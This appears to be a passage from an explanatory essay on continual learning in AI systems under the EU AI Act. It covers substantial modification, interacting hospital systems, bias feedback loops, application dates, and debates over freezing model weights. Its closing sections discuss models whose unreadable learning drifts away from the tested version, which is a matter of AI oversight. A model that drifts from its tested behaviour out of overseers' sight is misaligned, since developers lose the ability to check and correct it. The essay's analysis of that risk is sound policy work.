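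*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) shows how hard this exception can be to apply. Suppose a retailer retrains its hiring system on the latest twelve months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. The kind of data and the system's job are the same, but the risk to some applicants has changed. A provider can avoid repeated assessments by describing a wide range of future changes at the start, so the exception is only as strict as the first assessment. Schnurr recommends that the Commission's forthcoming guidelines list changes that do and don't count.

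Another of his examples involves a hospital with several connected AI systems. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system becomes more accurate after an update its provider had planned. But the alarm system's makers tested it with the old estimates, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse. The hospital as a whole may be less safe even though no single system has undergone a substantial modification.

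The Act also deals with feedback loops, in which a system's own output affects what it learns next. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring system that is biased against one group. The company hires fewer people from that group, and when it retrains the system on those decisions, the bias grows. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. It also calls for measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

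None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts them on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An assistant that only converts hotel bills would probably not count as high-risk, so its provider would have to decide for itself how much testing an update needs.

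### Whether to leave the weights frozen

In February 2026, Dario Amodei told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that one way to make AI safe might be to do without continual learning, which he doubted was necessary. He said that today's agents meet a million different situations, but with the same weights, so "the alignment is a constant thing", whereas agents that learned on the job would bring new alignment problems. He was discussing international treaties, and thought an agreement to avoid one particular path was at least conceivable, though he remained sceptical. In the same month, he told Patel there was a good chance that a single model would learn on the job within a year or two. The two statements are compatible, because a developer can expect to be able to build something and still think the world might be better off without it.

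Freezing a model also has a safety drawback, because it preserves the model's faults along with its good behaviour. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that a system able to learn permanently could also accept permanent corrections. If it misbehaved in an unfamiliar situation, its developer could retrain it quickly instead of adding another instruction to its prompt. A system that remembered its past actions could also explain them better, provided it was honest. If it kept its memories in ordinary language, people could read what it had learned. The essay cautions that a method that teaches skills well may not teach good values equally well.

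The essay's main concern is learning that people can't read and that can move a model arbitrarily far from the tested version. It argues that text-based learning with firm limits is much safer and may be enough for most office work. Companies might then keep their less restricted learners for internal research and sell tested snapshots of them. But if those learners turned out to be much more capable, competition could push companies to release the learners themselves, especially once open-weight versions existed.

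A treaty along the lines Amodei described would also have to define continual learning. Cursor's frequent updates and other developers' occasional new releases both change the weights in response to experience, and both go through tests first. A ban on only weight changes would still let an agent change its behaviour through its notes. A minimum testing period for each new version would be easier to enforce, but it would delay repairs as well as risky updates.
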